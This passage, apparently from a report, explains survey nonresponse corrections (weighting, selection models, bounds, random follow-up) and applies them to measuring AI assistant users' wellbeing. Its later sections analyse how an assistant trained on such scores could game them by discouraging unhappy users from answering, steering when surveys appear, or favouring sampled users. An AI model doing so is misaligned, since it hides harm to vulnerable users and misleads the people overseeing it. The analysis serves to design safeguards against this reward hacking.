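After a survey closes, a company can't collect the missing answers, but it can change how it calculates the average. Stantcheva (2023), in *How to Run Surveys*, sorts the corrections into four kinds: reweighting the answers, modeling who answers, putting bounds on the result, and filling in missing answers. MindSpot's researchers filled in missing answers using multiple imputation. The other three corrections are easiest to compare using the example of 1,000 users, where the true mean is 6.20 and the respondent mean is 6.76.

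### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting counts each answer 1/p times, where p is the probability that the person who gave it would respond. Stable users answer 40% of the time, so each of their answers stands for 2.5 users. Deteriorating users answer 10% of the time, so each of theirs stands for 10.

(320 × 2.5 × 7 + 20 × 10 × 3) / (320 × 2.5 + 20 × 10) = 6.20

The company doesn't know p and has to estimate it from its records. Suppose deteriorating users start leaving long gaps between sessions, and the company flags everyone who does. If it flags all 200 deteriorating users and nobody else, it can see that 20 of the 200 flagged users and 320 of the other 800 answered, and the calculation above is exactly right.

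Suppose the flag catches only 100 of them. Ten of those answer, so each answer still counts 10 times. The other 100 are mixed in with the 800 stable users, giving a group of 900 with 330 answers that average 6.88. The weighted average is 0.9 × 6.88 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.49. Weighting has removed about half of the error, and the company can't tell from the data that the other half remains.

Weighting also makes the result noisier, because a few answers get large weights. With the full flag, the 340 weighted answers are about as informative as 250 equally weighted ones. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, warns that the method is extremely sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If a model estimated deteriorating users' response rate at 5% instead of 10%, each of their answers would count 20 times and the average would be 5.67, almost as far below the truth as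 the raw average was above it. Statisticians often cap large weights to avoid this, but a cap of 5 in the example would leave the average at 6.56.

Weighting can make an average less accurate. If a survey has too many older people, who are happier, and too many lonely people, the two errors may roughly cancel. Weighting by age removes only the first error, which leaves the average too low.

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with prediction. The company first predicts every user's score from the records and averages the predictions. For each person who answered, it then subtracts the predicted score from the actual one and weights the difference by 1/p. It averages these weighted errors over all users and adds the result to the average prediction. The estimate is right if either the predictions or the response probabilities are right. For instance, if the company predicts 6.76 for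 everyone but has the correct probabilities, the weighted errors average −0.56 and the estimate is 6.20. If its predictions are right (7 and 3), the errors are zero, so wrong probabilities don't change the estimate. The method protects well against a badly chosen formula but not against a missing record, because the predictions and the probabilities rely on the same flag. With a flag that catches half the deteriorating users, the doubly robust estimate is 6.49 again.

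### Heckman's selection model

In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), the economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for causes of response that nobody recorded. He treated the bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression, and applied the idea to women's labor supply, where researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. The study of donated Character.AI chats used a model of this type.

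It has two equations. In the simplest version, with Z standing for something that affects whether people answer,

wellbeing: Y = a + e

a user answers if: c + d × Z + u > 0

Here a is the true mean, e is everything that makes one user's wellbeing differ from it, and u is everything unrecorded that makes a user more or less willing to answer. The model assumes that e and u follow bell curves and allows them to be correlated. If they are, the respondents' average is off by a predictable amount:

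respondent mean = a + k × λ

k is the correlation between e and u times the standard deviation of wellbeing. The correction term λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the response rate. It equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, divided by the share who answer. The same ratio gives the rough trimming bounds for chatbot trials. λ is 1.08 when 34% answer, 0.77 when 52% answer, and zero when everyone does.

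With one response rate there is one equation and two unknowns, a and k. That is why the model needs Z: something that changes response but has no connection to wellbeing. Suppose the company gives half its users, picked by chance, a larger survey prompt, which raises response to 60% among stable users and 20% among deteriorating ones. Overall 52% now answer, with an average of 6.69. So

6.76 = a + 1.08 × k

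6.69 = a + 0.77 × k

With unrounded figures, k is 0.23 and a is 6.51. The average fell as more people answered, and the model in effect extends that trend to a response rate of 100%.

The estimate is still 0.31 too high, even though the larger prompt met all the method's requirements. Users in this example score either 7 or 3, but the model extrapolates as if scores followed a bell curve. If they had, with the same true mean and the same first result, the larger prompt would have produced an average of 6.60 and the model would have returned 6.20. The company has only the two averages, so it can't tell which of these distributions its users' scores follow.

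A bad choice of Z is worse. Suppose the company has no experiment and uses heavy versus light use as Z. Light users answer 34% of the time and average 6.76, while heavy users answer 52% of the time and average 7.00 because they are happier. The model assumes that use is unrelated to wellbeing, so it attributes the difference in averages to happy people being reluctant to answer. It then estimates the true mean at 7.58, higher than either group's average.

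Analysts sometimes fit the model without such a variable. The software still produces an estimate, but the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Worst-case bounds

A company can also set bounds on the mean without guessing how the users who didn't answer would have scored. On a scale from 0 to 10, each of those 660 users must score between 0 and 10. The 340 answers add up to 2,300 points, so the true mean for all 1,000 users is at least 2,300 / 1,000 = 2.30 and at most (2,300 + 6,600) / 1,000 = 8.90.

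The width of this range, 6.60, is the share who didn't answer times the length of the scale. A million users with the same response rate would give the same range. Charles Manski, an economist who developed such bounds, has long argued that they should accompany official statistics. In *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* (2016), he notes that agencies usually publish single figures, based on weights and imputations that assume nonresponse is random among people with the same records.

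Election polls show how wide bounds can be when few people respond. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times and Siena College poll from summer 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses, a rate of 1.4%. They reported a margin of error of 2.8 points. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump. Without assumptions about nonrespondents, his true share could be anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%.

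If a company must publish one number without assuming anything about silent users, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the range, because this minimizes the largest possible error. Here the midpoint is 5.60, which can be wrong by at most 3.30, while the respondent mean can be wrong by as much as 4.46. Counting every silent user as a 5 gives the same number, so the midpoint would make a poor training target, for the reasons that apply to any fixed score for silence.

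The 660 users who didn't respond are very unlikely to all be at 0 or all at 10, and each further assumption about their scores that the company can defend narrows the range.

| Assumption | Range for the true mean |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 to 8.90 |
| Silent users are on average no better off than respondents | 2.30 to 6.76 |
| The two averages are within 1 point of each other | 6.10 to 7.42 |
| The two averages are within half a point of each other | 6.43 to 7.09 |
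| At every level of wellbeing, 5% to 50% of users answer | 5.56 to 6.84 |
| At every level of wellbeing, 10% to 40% of users answer | 6.20 to 6.80 |

The range in the fourth row doesn't contain the true value because the assumption behind it is false. Silent users in the example average 5.91, which is 0.86 below respondents.

The last two rows limit how many users each answer can represent. If between 10% and 40% of users at each score answer, the 20 threes represent between 50 and 200 users, and the 320 sevens represent at least 800. Since there are 1,000 users, the mean must be between 6.20 and 6.80. The assumption also rules out a group of users at, say, 1 who are missing from the answers, because some of them would have answered. It would fail if everyone that unhappy had already left.

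Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2019) developed intervals that require minimal assumptions about who takes part, and showed how facts about the whole population can narrow them. One such fact is the total number of users, here 1,000, which a company always knows. Lee's trimming bounds are narrower because they rely on an assumption about how two groups differ. A tipping-point analysis starts from a conclusion and works back to the assumption that would overturn it.

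Even the narrowest range in the table is too wide to help a company choose between two versions that differ by a tenth of a point. It is still worth publishing next to the corrected average, because it shows how much of the average's precision comes from the data rather than from assumptions.

### Two large surveys of vaccination

Companies can rarely check a corrected average, because nobody knows the true wellbeing of all their users. Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination could be checked, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. Facebook showed the first to its users for Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group. The Census Bureau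 ran the second, the Household Pulse, by text message and email. The third was a much smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos.

| | Delphi–Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race and ethnicity | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, in some waves party |
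| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

If the CDC's own figures were off by 5%, the first two errors could be as small as 14 and 11 points, which is still far too large. The small poll's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Facebook's were too narrow to see on a graph and never contained it.

Only about 7% of the people invited answered the Household Pulse survey, and roughly 1% of Facebook users who saw the invitation on a given day answered the Facebook survey (Andridge, 2023, *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*).

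Part of Facebook's error arose because it didn't weight by education. People with no more than a high school education make up 39% of American adults but were only 21% of its weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Household Pulse weighted by both education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Among people of the same age, education and race, those who were vaccinated must have been more likely to answer. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political party and living in the countryside mattered, and neither large survey adjusted for them.

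They also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, to roughly imitate Facebook's weights. Its overestimate rose from 1 point to 2, while Facebook's was 11 points at the time. So most of the difference between the two surveys came from whom they had recruited rather than how they were weighted. Ipsos recruits its panel by mail from a list of addresses and lends tablets to people without internet access. Being small was no advantage in itself, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure.

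### Why a quarter of a million answers did not help

Meng derived an exact formula for the error of a respondent mean:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's score and whether they answered (1 for yes, 0 for no). This is the earlier covariance formula with whether each person answered in place of their response probability. In the example of 1,000 users, f is 0.34, σ is 1.6 and ρ is 0.25, which gives 0.25 × 1.39 × 1.6 = 0.56.

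For the Facebook survey, 250,000 answers from 255 million adults make f about 0.001, so the square root is about 32. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is close to 0.5. An error of 0.17 therefore requires a correlation ρ of only about 0.011, which most researchers would dismiss. In a random sample, though, ρ would typically be around 0.00006.

The number of answers appears in the formula only as a share of the population. A quarter of a million people is a tiny fraction of American adults, so the square root turns a very small correlation into a large error. A random sample of about eight people would typically be off by 17 points too, and Bradley and colleagues accordingly estimated that the survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was under 10.

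More answers raise f and lower the square root, which shrinks the error if ρ stays the same, but ρ often changes. When both groups in the example doubled their response probabilities, f rose from 0.34 to 0.68 and ρ from 0.25 to 0.51, so the error stayed at 0.56. More answers reliably narrow the confidence interval, even around a wrong estimate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

Weights help by bringing ρ closer to zero, but they also lower the effective sample size, so they reduce the error only if the first effect is larger. Researchers can't check this from the answers alone, because calculating ρ requires the true value from another source, such as an election result or a count of vaccine doses.

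### A correction that allows for the unseen answer

Andridge reanalyzed both large surveys with a method that allows response to depend on vaccination itself. The method first predicts each respondent's vaccination from age, gender, education, race and ethnicity. It then uses census data to estimate the gap between the average prediction for all adults and the average for respondents. It assumes that actual vaccination among people who didn't answer differs from that among respondents in the same direction, by some multiple of that gap.

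The multiple depends on r, the correlation between the predictions and an underlying tendency to be vaccinated. It ranges from r, if answers are missing at random, to 1/r, if response depends only on vaccination. In the spring waves r was 0.5, so the range was 0.5 to 2 times the gap.

The resulting ranges contained the official figure in every wave of both surveys, while the intervals around the published estimates contained it only twice. The middle of the range was very close for Facebook but overcorrected the Household Pulse in the early waves. This is the best evidence here that a correction can work when answers are missing not at random. However, Andridge did the analysis after the official figures were known, on one outcome that demographics predict fairly well. For reluctance to be vaccinated, which demographics predicted less well, the ranges were 30 to 40 points wide.

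Wellbeing would probably be harder still, because use of Claude was so weakly related to it. If r were 0.1, the multiple would run from 0.1 to 10, a range too wide to be useful. And if respondents matched the population on everything recorded, the gap would be zero and so would the estimated bias, however many unhappy users had not responded.

### Wrong levels, usable changes

The designers of the Facebook survey objected that they had built it to detect trends. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argue in *Big data, big problems* that a biased survey can still detect trends if its bias stays constant or changes slowly. By early May, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed well with the official ranking.

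Later work partly supports them. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that the survey's estimates of weekly change in vaccination in the United States had a median effective sample size of 10,113, compared with 15 for its estimates of the level. In India, where the survey overstated vaccination by a median of 39 points, the median effective sample size was 1,922 for weekly change and 2 for the level.

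But small errors in weekly changes add up when they are all in the same direction. The median weekly error in the United States was 0.7 points, or about 10 points over 14 weeks. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. They note that this could happen even if no one's willingness to answer changed. As vaccination came to depend on personal choice instead of eligibility, it may have become more closely associated with being the kind of person who answers surveys.

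A company that tracks wellbeing from week to week could therefore learn something from a biased score, as long as nothing pushes the bias in one direction, as training on the score does.

### Corrections under training

In the earlier example, the flag catches half of the deteriorating users and the weighted score is 6.49. If a new version of the assistant lowers the response rate of the 100 deteriorating users it misses from 10% to 2%, two of them answer instead of ten. When the company re-fits its weights, it has 322 answers from the 900 unflagged users, averaging 6.98, and the weighted score becomes 0.9 × 6.98 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.58. The score has risen by 0.09 although no user's wellbeing has changed.

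One reply is that a company can re-estimate its weights as often as it likes, since it always knows who answered. The table shows whether this works under three changes that do not affect anyone's wellbeing, so the true mean stays at 6.20.

| Change caused by the new version | Score with old weights | Score with re-fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.49 | 6.49 |
| Flagged users answer 2% of the time, not 10% | 6.79 | 6.49 |
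| Unflagged deteriorating users answer 2% of the time, not 10% | 6.57 | 6.58 |
| Half of the flagged users no longer trigger the flag | 6.62 | 6.63 |

Re-estimation completely undoes the change among flagged users, though with only two answers left in that group the result would be very noisy. It does nothing about the unflagged ones, whom the company cannot tell apart from the rest of a large, mostly contented group whose response rate has slipped from 36.7% to 35.8%. Among 1,000 users, that drop could easily be due to chance. Among a million, it would be obvious, and the company would also see fewer low scores, but that could also happen because fewer people were deteriorating.

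The problem in the last row is different because the flag depends on gaps between sessions. An assistant that gets unhappy users to open the app more often will shorten those gaps without making anyone happier. Basing the flag on behavior from before the new version prevents this, but the flag then misses everyone who starts to deteriorate afterwards.

Richer records work better. If the flag caught 180 of the 200 deteriorating users, the weighted score would start at 6.26, and preventing the other 20 from responding at all could raise it only to 6.28. The incentive also changes. The next table uses weighted scores to repeat the earlier comparison between raising 50 deteriorating users from 3 to 5 and cutting the whole group's response rate to 2%. It assumes that the flag catches the same share of the 50 as of the whole group.

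| Share of deteriorating users flagged | Gain from helping 50 of them | Gain from cutting their response to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw average) | +0.03 | +0.19 |
| Half | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| 90% | +0.09 | +0.02 |

In this example, helping deteriorating users raises the score more than silencing them once the records identify about 60% of them. With good enough records, weighting can therefore make the score much safer to train on, as well as correct a report. But it is doubtful that any company has such records. Module counts at MindSpot came close to what is needed, while data on Claude use do not. The text of conversations might reveal more, but an assistant influences what people tell it, as in the simulations of Ash.

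A company could also survey everyone once, calculate ρ, and use it to correct later scores. In the example, ρ would be 0.25 and the corrected score would fall from 6.76 to 6.20. If training then cut deteriorating users' response rate to 2%, the respondent mean would be 6.95 and the true ρ would be 0.32. Correcting with the old ρ would give 6.37, an apparent improvement of 0.17 even though wellbeing had not changed. To detect the error, the company would have to measure ρ again, which requires new answers from people who had stopped responding.

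## Random prompts, random incentives and follow-up of people who did not answer

A company needs follow-up answers from only a small share of the people who did not answer, if it picks them at random. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this for mail surveys in 1946. Researchers mail a questionnaire to everyone, draw a random sample of the people who don't return it, and interview that sample in person. They then weight each interview by the number of nonrespondents it represents.

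### A random sample of nonrespondents

In the example of 1,000 users, the 660 who did not answer are 480 stable users at 7 and 180 deteriorating users at 3, who together average 5.91. If the company gets answers from a random 100 of them, their average will be close to that, and the combined estimate is

0.34 × 6.76 + 0.66 × 5.91 = 6.20

This doesn't require any assumption about why people didn't answer. The company chooses whom to follow up at random, so the 100 resemble the 660 even in ways that nobody recorded.

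The estimate has a larger standard error than the original average. Nonrespondents' scores have a standard deviation of 1.78, so the follow-up contributes a standard error of 0.66 × 1.78 / √100 = 0.12, and the 340 original answers add almost nothing to that error. The 95% interval runs from about 5.97 to 6.43, which excludes the respondent mean of 6.76.

The method depends on nearly everyone in the follow-up replying. About 73 of the 100 people followed up would be stable and 27 would be deteriorating. If only 60 reply, in the same proportions, the estimate stays unbiased but its standard error rises to 0.15. If stable and deteriorating people reply at different rates, the estimate becomes biased again.

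| Follow-up replies, stable / deteriorating | Average of the replies | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 10 | 6.33 | 6.48 |
| 60 / 0 | 7.00 | 6.92 |
| 33 / 27 | 5.20 | 5.73 |

In the second row, the follow-up makes the estimate worse than the respondent mean. The company could weight the 60 replies to represent all 100, but *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* makes clear that such adjustments assume the follow-up answers are missing at random, the assumption the follow-up was meant to replace. Still, an incomplete follow-up narrows the worst-case bounds. With the replies in the first row, the true mean must be between 4.81 and 7.45, compared with 2.30 to 8.90 before the follow-up.

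Follow-up can get answers from most people who did not respond to the first survey. Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, describes a survey of about 165,000 nurses, in which 27% responded in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers then drew a random sample of 1,300 nonrespondents. Payments and, above all, a shorter questionnaire helped them get answers from 91% of this sample.

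The nonrespondents were more often men and less often white, but they felt much the same about their work. On a seven-point burnout question, both groups averaged 3.11 in California, while in Pennsylvania the nonrespondents averaged 3.37 and the original respondents 3.24. For the California question, the follow-up only added noise, making the total error about five times that of the original average. As Smith points out, nobody could have known this without the follow-up. In the 1,000-user example, a follow-up of 100 gives the better estimate when the bias exceeds about 0.11.

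Smith says researchers rarely use the method, partly because people who ignored one survey tend to ignore the next, and partly because survey teams prefer to spend their whole budget on the largest possible first sample.

### Tracing people who have left

Follow-up matters most when the people who left differ sharply from those who stayed. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, listed all 165,464 adults on HIV treatment who had visited any of 64 Zambian clinics in a two-year period. Of these, 28,111 were more than 90 days late for an appointment. Health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 of these late patients by telephone and in person. Each clinic got its names in random order, in blocks of 25, which kept tracers from starting with the easiest cases.

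Tracers found out whether 2,163 (75%) of the patients they sought were alive, and an estimated 17% of the patients lost to follow-up had died. Including these results raised estimated two-year mortality among all patients from 1.9% to 7.0%. The unknown outcomes of the remaining quarter could still change that estimate, and at some clinics tracers got answers for only 54%.

A company looking for former users has to reach the users themselves, because relatives can report a death but not how lonely someone feels.

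### Random payments in Norway

Researchers can randomly vary the incentive to take part instead of following up with people who did not answer. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) describes such an experiment in a survey of Norwegian adults about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway drew 10,000 people at random and invited 92% of them to answer online. It randomly assigned them different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Among those offered nothing, 45.7% took part. A 1% or 5% chance raised this to about 47.5%, and a 7% or 10% chance to 51.6%.

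The researchers could link everyone, including nonrespondents, to official records of jobs and earnings. The population earned an average of $3,096 a month before the lockdown. Respondents offered nothing had earned about $570 a month more than that, and those offered the best chance of a card had earned about $930 more. The incentives therefore raised both the response rate and the bias.

The survey answers alone also showed signs of bias. In the unpaid group, 7.5% of respondents had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% in the high-payment group. Random assignment had made the groups alike, so a difference between their respondents means that at least one set of answers is biased.

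The same logic shows who the extra respondents were. If a payment never puts anyone off, the high-payment group contains everyone who would answer for nothing plus some people who answer only for the payment. The average earnings of these extra people are

(51.6% × 4,026 − 45.7% × 3,666) / (51.6% − 45.7%) ≈ $6,800

Adjusting for known characteristics did not remove the bias. Weights based on people's municipalities had little effect on it. Weights based on age, sex, immigration status and schooling often increased the bias, and in the high-payment group they raised the error in the estimated rate of job loss from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. Machine learning and imputation also left substantial bias.

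Dutz and colleagues then tried methods that allow for unrecorded factors that affect whether people respond. The table shows their estimates of the share of people employed before the lockdown. The true share was 57%.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Unpaid respondents, no correction | 63% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Worst-case bounds, using the random payments | 34% to 83% |
| Straight-line extrapolation from the payments | 77% |
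| Heckman's selection model | 83% |

The two methods that gave a single number did worse than no correction. Payments brought in people who were more often employed than other respondents, so both methods estimated that the remaining nonrespondents were also more often employed, when they were actually less often employed.

The likely reason is that there were two kinds of nonrespondents. Some saw the invitation and declined, perhaps because they were busy and well paid. Others never saw it and probably had weaker ties to work. Reminders reached more of the second kind. Among people who answered without payment, those who answered only after the April 27 reminder had earned $3,244 a month, compared with $3,746 for those who answered earlier. People who answered early but only for a payment had earned about $6,770.

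The researchers built a model that includes both people who decline and people who don't see the invitation. They used the payments to learn about the first group and the reminder to learn about the second. The model also relies on assumptions, including that 40% of people never saw any invitation. The researchers chose that figure with survey staff at Statistics Norway, and changing it to 32% or 48% made little difference.

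When the model also assumed that outcomes change linearly with reluctance, it estimated the share of people with large earnings losses at 16.5%, very close to the truth. Its range for earnings after the lockdown, $2,342 to $3,546, contained the true $2,981. The model beat the other methods that allow for unrecorded causes, but its range for earnings before the lockdown, $4,171 to $4,376, was further from the true $3,096 than the uncorrected average was.

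### What random incentives could tell an AI company

An AI company could randomly vary the payment, the size of the survey prompt or the number of reminders. This need not cost more, as the Becker Friedman Institute notes in its summary of the Norwegian study, because a company can distribute an existing incentive budget randomly.

Survey researchers usually can't separate people who never saw an invitation from those who ignored it, as Stantcheva observes. An AI company's logs record who opened the app and whether the prompt appeared, so the company would not have to guess, as Statistics Norway did with its 40% figure.

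The main disadvantage of reminders is that wellbeing can change between the invitation and the reminder. Dutz and colleagues assume that the answer stays the same, which they consider reasonable for past earnings but less so for attitudes. A payment might also make people answer more cheerfully. In Norway, 98% of answers about unemployment claims matched official records, but there are no such records for checking answers about loneliness.

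Comparing the groups is most useful as a warning of nonresponse bias, but it can easily miss that bias. In the earlier example, a larger prompt lowered the respondent mean from 6.76 to 6.69, and the company would need roughly 7,000 users in each group to detect that difference reliably. If the larger prompt had doubled everyone's response probability, the bias would have stayed the same and the comparison would not have revealed it.

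*A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes extrapolating from early to late respondents, which doesn't require randomly assigned payments. In Norway, late respondents' earnings correctly indicated the direction of nonresponse bias, while paid respondents' earnings indicated the wrong direction. A company with only survey answers could not have known which group to rely on.

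### Drawing the sample where the assistant cannot reach it

Randomly selecting whom to ask is easier than randomizing payments. In *HaTS*, Müller and Sedley describe a system that Google began developing in 2006 to survey people inside its products. Software assigns each user at random to a week of the year and invites them if they visit in that week. It then doesn't invite them again for 12 weeks, so it invites at most about 8% of users in any week. Because it samples users rather than page views, visiting more often within a week doesn't raise a user's chance of being invited.

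Someone who opens the product one week in four is still a quarter as likely to get an invitation as someone who opens it every week. A company can correct for this with inverse probability weights if it logs each user's chance of selection when it makes the draw. These weights are exact because the company set the selection probabilities, whereas it can only estimate the chance that someone will answer.

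While an assistant is being trained, separate software should randomly choose whom to survey and when, and do so before the conversation starts. The assistant then can't steer surveys toward satisfied users by eliciting a "thanks" or deciding when the survey appears. It also should not know who is in the sample, or it could learn to treat those users better than everyone else.

To include people who have left, the company needs to finalize its list of eligible users before the period starts and try to contact everyone it samples from that list, by email if they no longer open the app. Suppose, as before, that half of the 200 deteriorating users have left, half of the remaining 100 never see the ordinary prompt, and 40% of those who see any prompt reply.

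| Design | Answers from deteriorating users | Respondent mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 20 | 6.76 |
| Random prompts that reach all current users | 40 | 6.56 |
| The same, plus email to those who left, 20% of whom reply | 60 | 6.37 |
| The same, with 40% of those who left replying | 80 | 6.20 |

A survey of current users would give an average of 6.56 even if all of them answered. That average is correct for current users, but it excludes people who have left, so it rises whenever unhappy people leave. A fixed list of users shows that people have left, but it doesn't change the score unless those people answer.

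American hospitals have a similar arrangement for a score that affects their income. HCAHPS is a national survey of hospital patients, and its results made up 25% of the payments in a quality incentive program in 2022, according to *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients*. If a hospital uses an outside survey firm, the hospital supplies the list of discharged patients, and the firm works out who is eligible and draws the sample. In its training slides, HCAHPS (2026) also tells hospitals not to influence patients about the survey. Patients get the questionnaire between 48 hours and six weeks after they leave the hospital (HCAHPS, 2024). Hospitals may choose a version in which interviewers telephone people who don't return the mailed form.

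### Publishing the counts

A company should also publish how many people it lost at each stage. The following table uses the same 1,000 users and assumes that the users whose wellbeing was deteriorating are exactly those whose use was falling.

| Trend in use | Eligible | Still active | Saw the prompt | Answered | Answered, of those prompted | Answered, of those eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
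| Steady | 800 | 800 | 800 | 320 | 40% | 40% |
| Falling | 200 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 10% |

The response rate among people who saw the prompt again shows no problem, but the last column shows that the score barely covers people who are using the product less. Comparing these counts between versions of an assistant would reveal a version that had lost such people. HCAHPS's *What's New* (2026) lists regular releases of response rates for each survey method, so publishing such figures is practical.

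The counts don't remove any incentive, because an optimizer that uses only the score gains as much as before. They help only if someone is willing to reject a version with a better score but worse counts. They also miss unhappy users whose level of use stays the same.

### Costs

Contacting people who left requires the company to keep their addresses and a record that they used the product. That record may be sensitive if they used the product to discuss their mental health. Someone who deletes an account can reasonably expect not to hear from the company again. The company can still include these people in the count of eligible users without keeping their names, and treat their scores as unknown.

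Repeated requests can also burden people who are unwell, and payments put the most pressure on those who need money. The nurses' survey suggests a gentler approach of asking the follow-up sample very little. Asking only one or two questions, offering a clear way to refuse and limiting reminders would probably lose some answers, but reducing the burden on people justifies that loss. A company should also stop asking users who report suicidal thoughts, as the researchers in the German panic trial did, and publish how many people it stopped asking.

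Using a second channel may change people's answers. If people report wellbeing 0.3 points higher on the telephone than in an app, a telephone follow-up of the 660 nonrespondents would raise the combined estimate by 0.2 points. Researchers can measure this effect by assigning the channel at random. *Mode Effects Between Mobile Web and Telephone Surveys on Patient Experience Scores* reports on a trial that randomly assigned 3,200 South Korean hospital patients, half to each method.

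Small follow-up samples are enough to detect a bias of half a point, but not to choose between similar versions. To reliably detect a true difference of 0.1 points, a company would need around 2,200 completed follow-ups per version. At $10 each, these would cost $22,000 per version, which a large company can afford for a major release but not for every small change. The answers would also be far too few and arrive too late for training on single conversations.

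### What training could still exploit

Follow-up corrects a report and also changes what an optimizer gains. The next table again compares raising 50 deteriorating users from 3 to 5 with cutting the whole group's response to the first survey from 10% to 2%. "Partial follow-up" means that 60% of the sample reply, in the proportions of the 50 / 10 example.

| Score used to choose between versions | Gain from helping 50 users | Gain from silencing the group |
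|---|---|---|
| Respondent mean | +0.03 | +0.19 |
| Partial follow-up | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Complete follow-up | +0.10 | 0 |
| Partial follow-up, which the assistant also discourages people from answering | +0.07 | +0.39 |

If a follow-up survey gets answers from everyone who skipped the first, the assistant gains nothing by discouraging people from answering the first one. A partial follow-up removes most of the incentive to discourage them, as long as the assistant affects only the first survey.

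The last row assumes that the new version cuts deteriorating users' replies to the follow-up by the same four fifths. The gain from losing their replies is then twice what it was with the plain respondent mean, because each follow-up answer represents several people. Replies could drop like this if a bad experience with the assistant makes people ignore anything the company sends. Random selection can't prevent the drop, because it only determines whom the company asks.

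An independent survey organization might get replies from people who no longer trust the company. The company could also set a minimum follow-up response rate in advance, with a separate minimum for users whose activity was falling before the test. If the response rate fell below either minimum, the company would not use the score to choose between versions.
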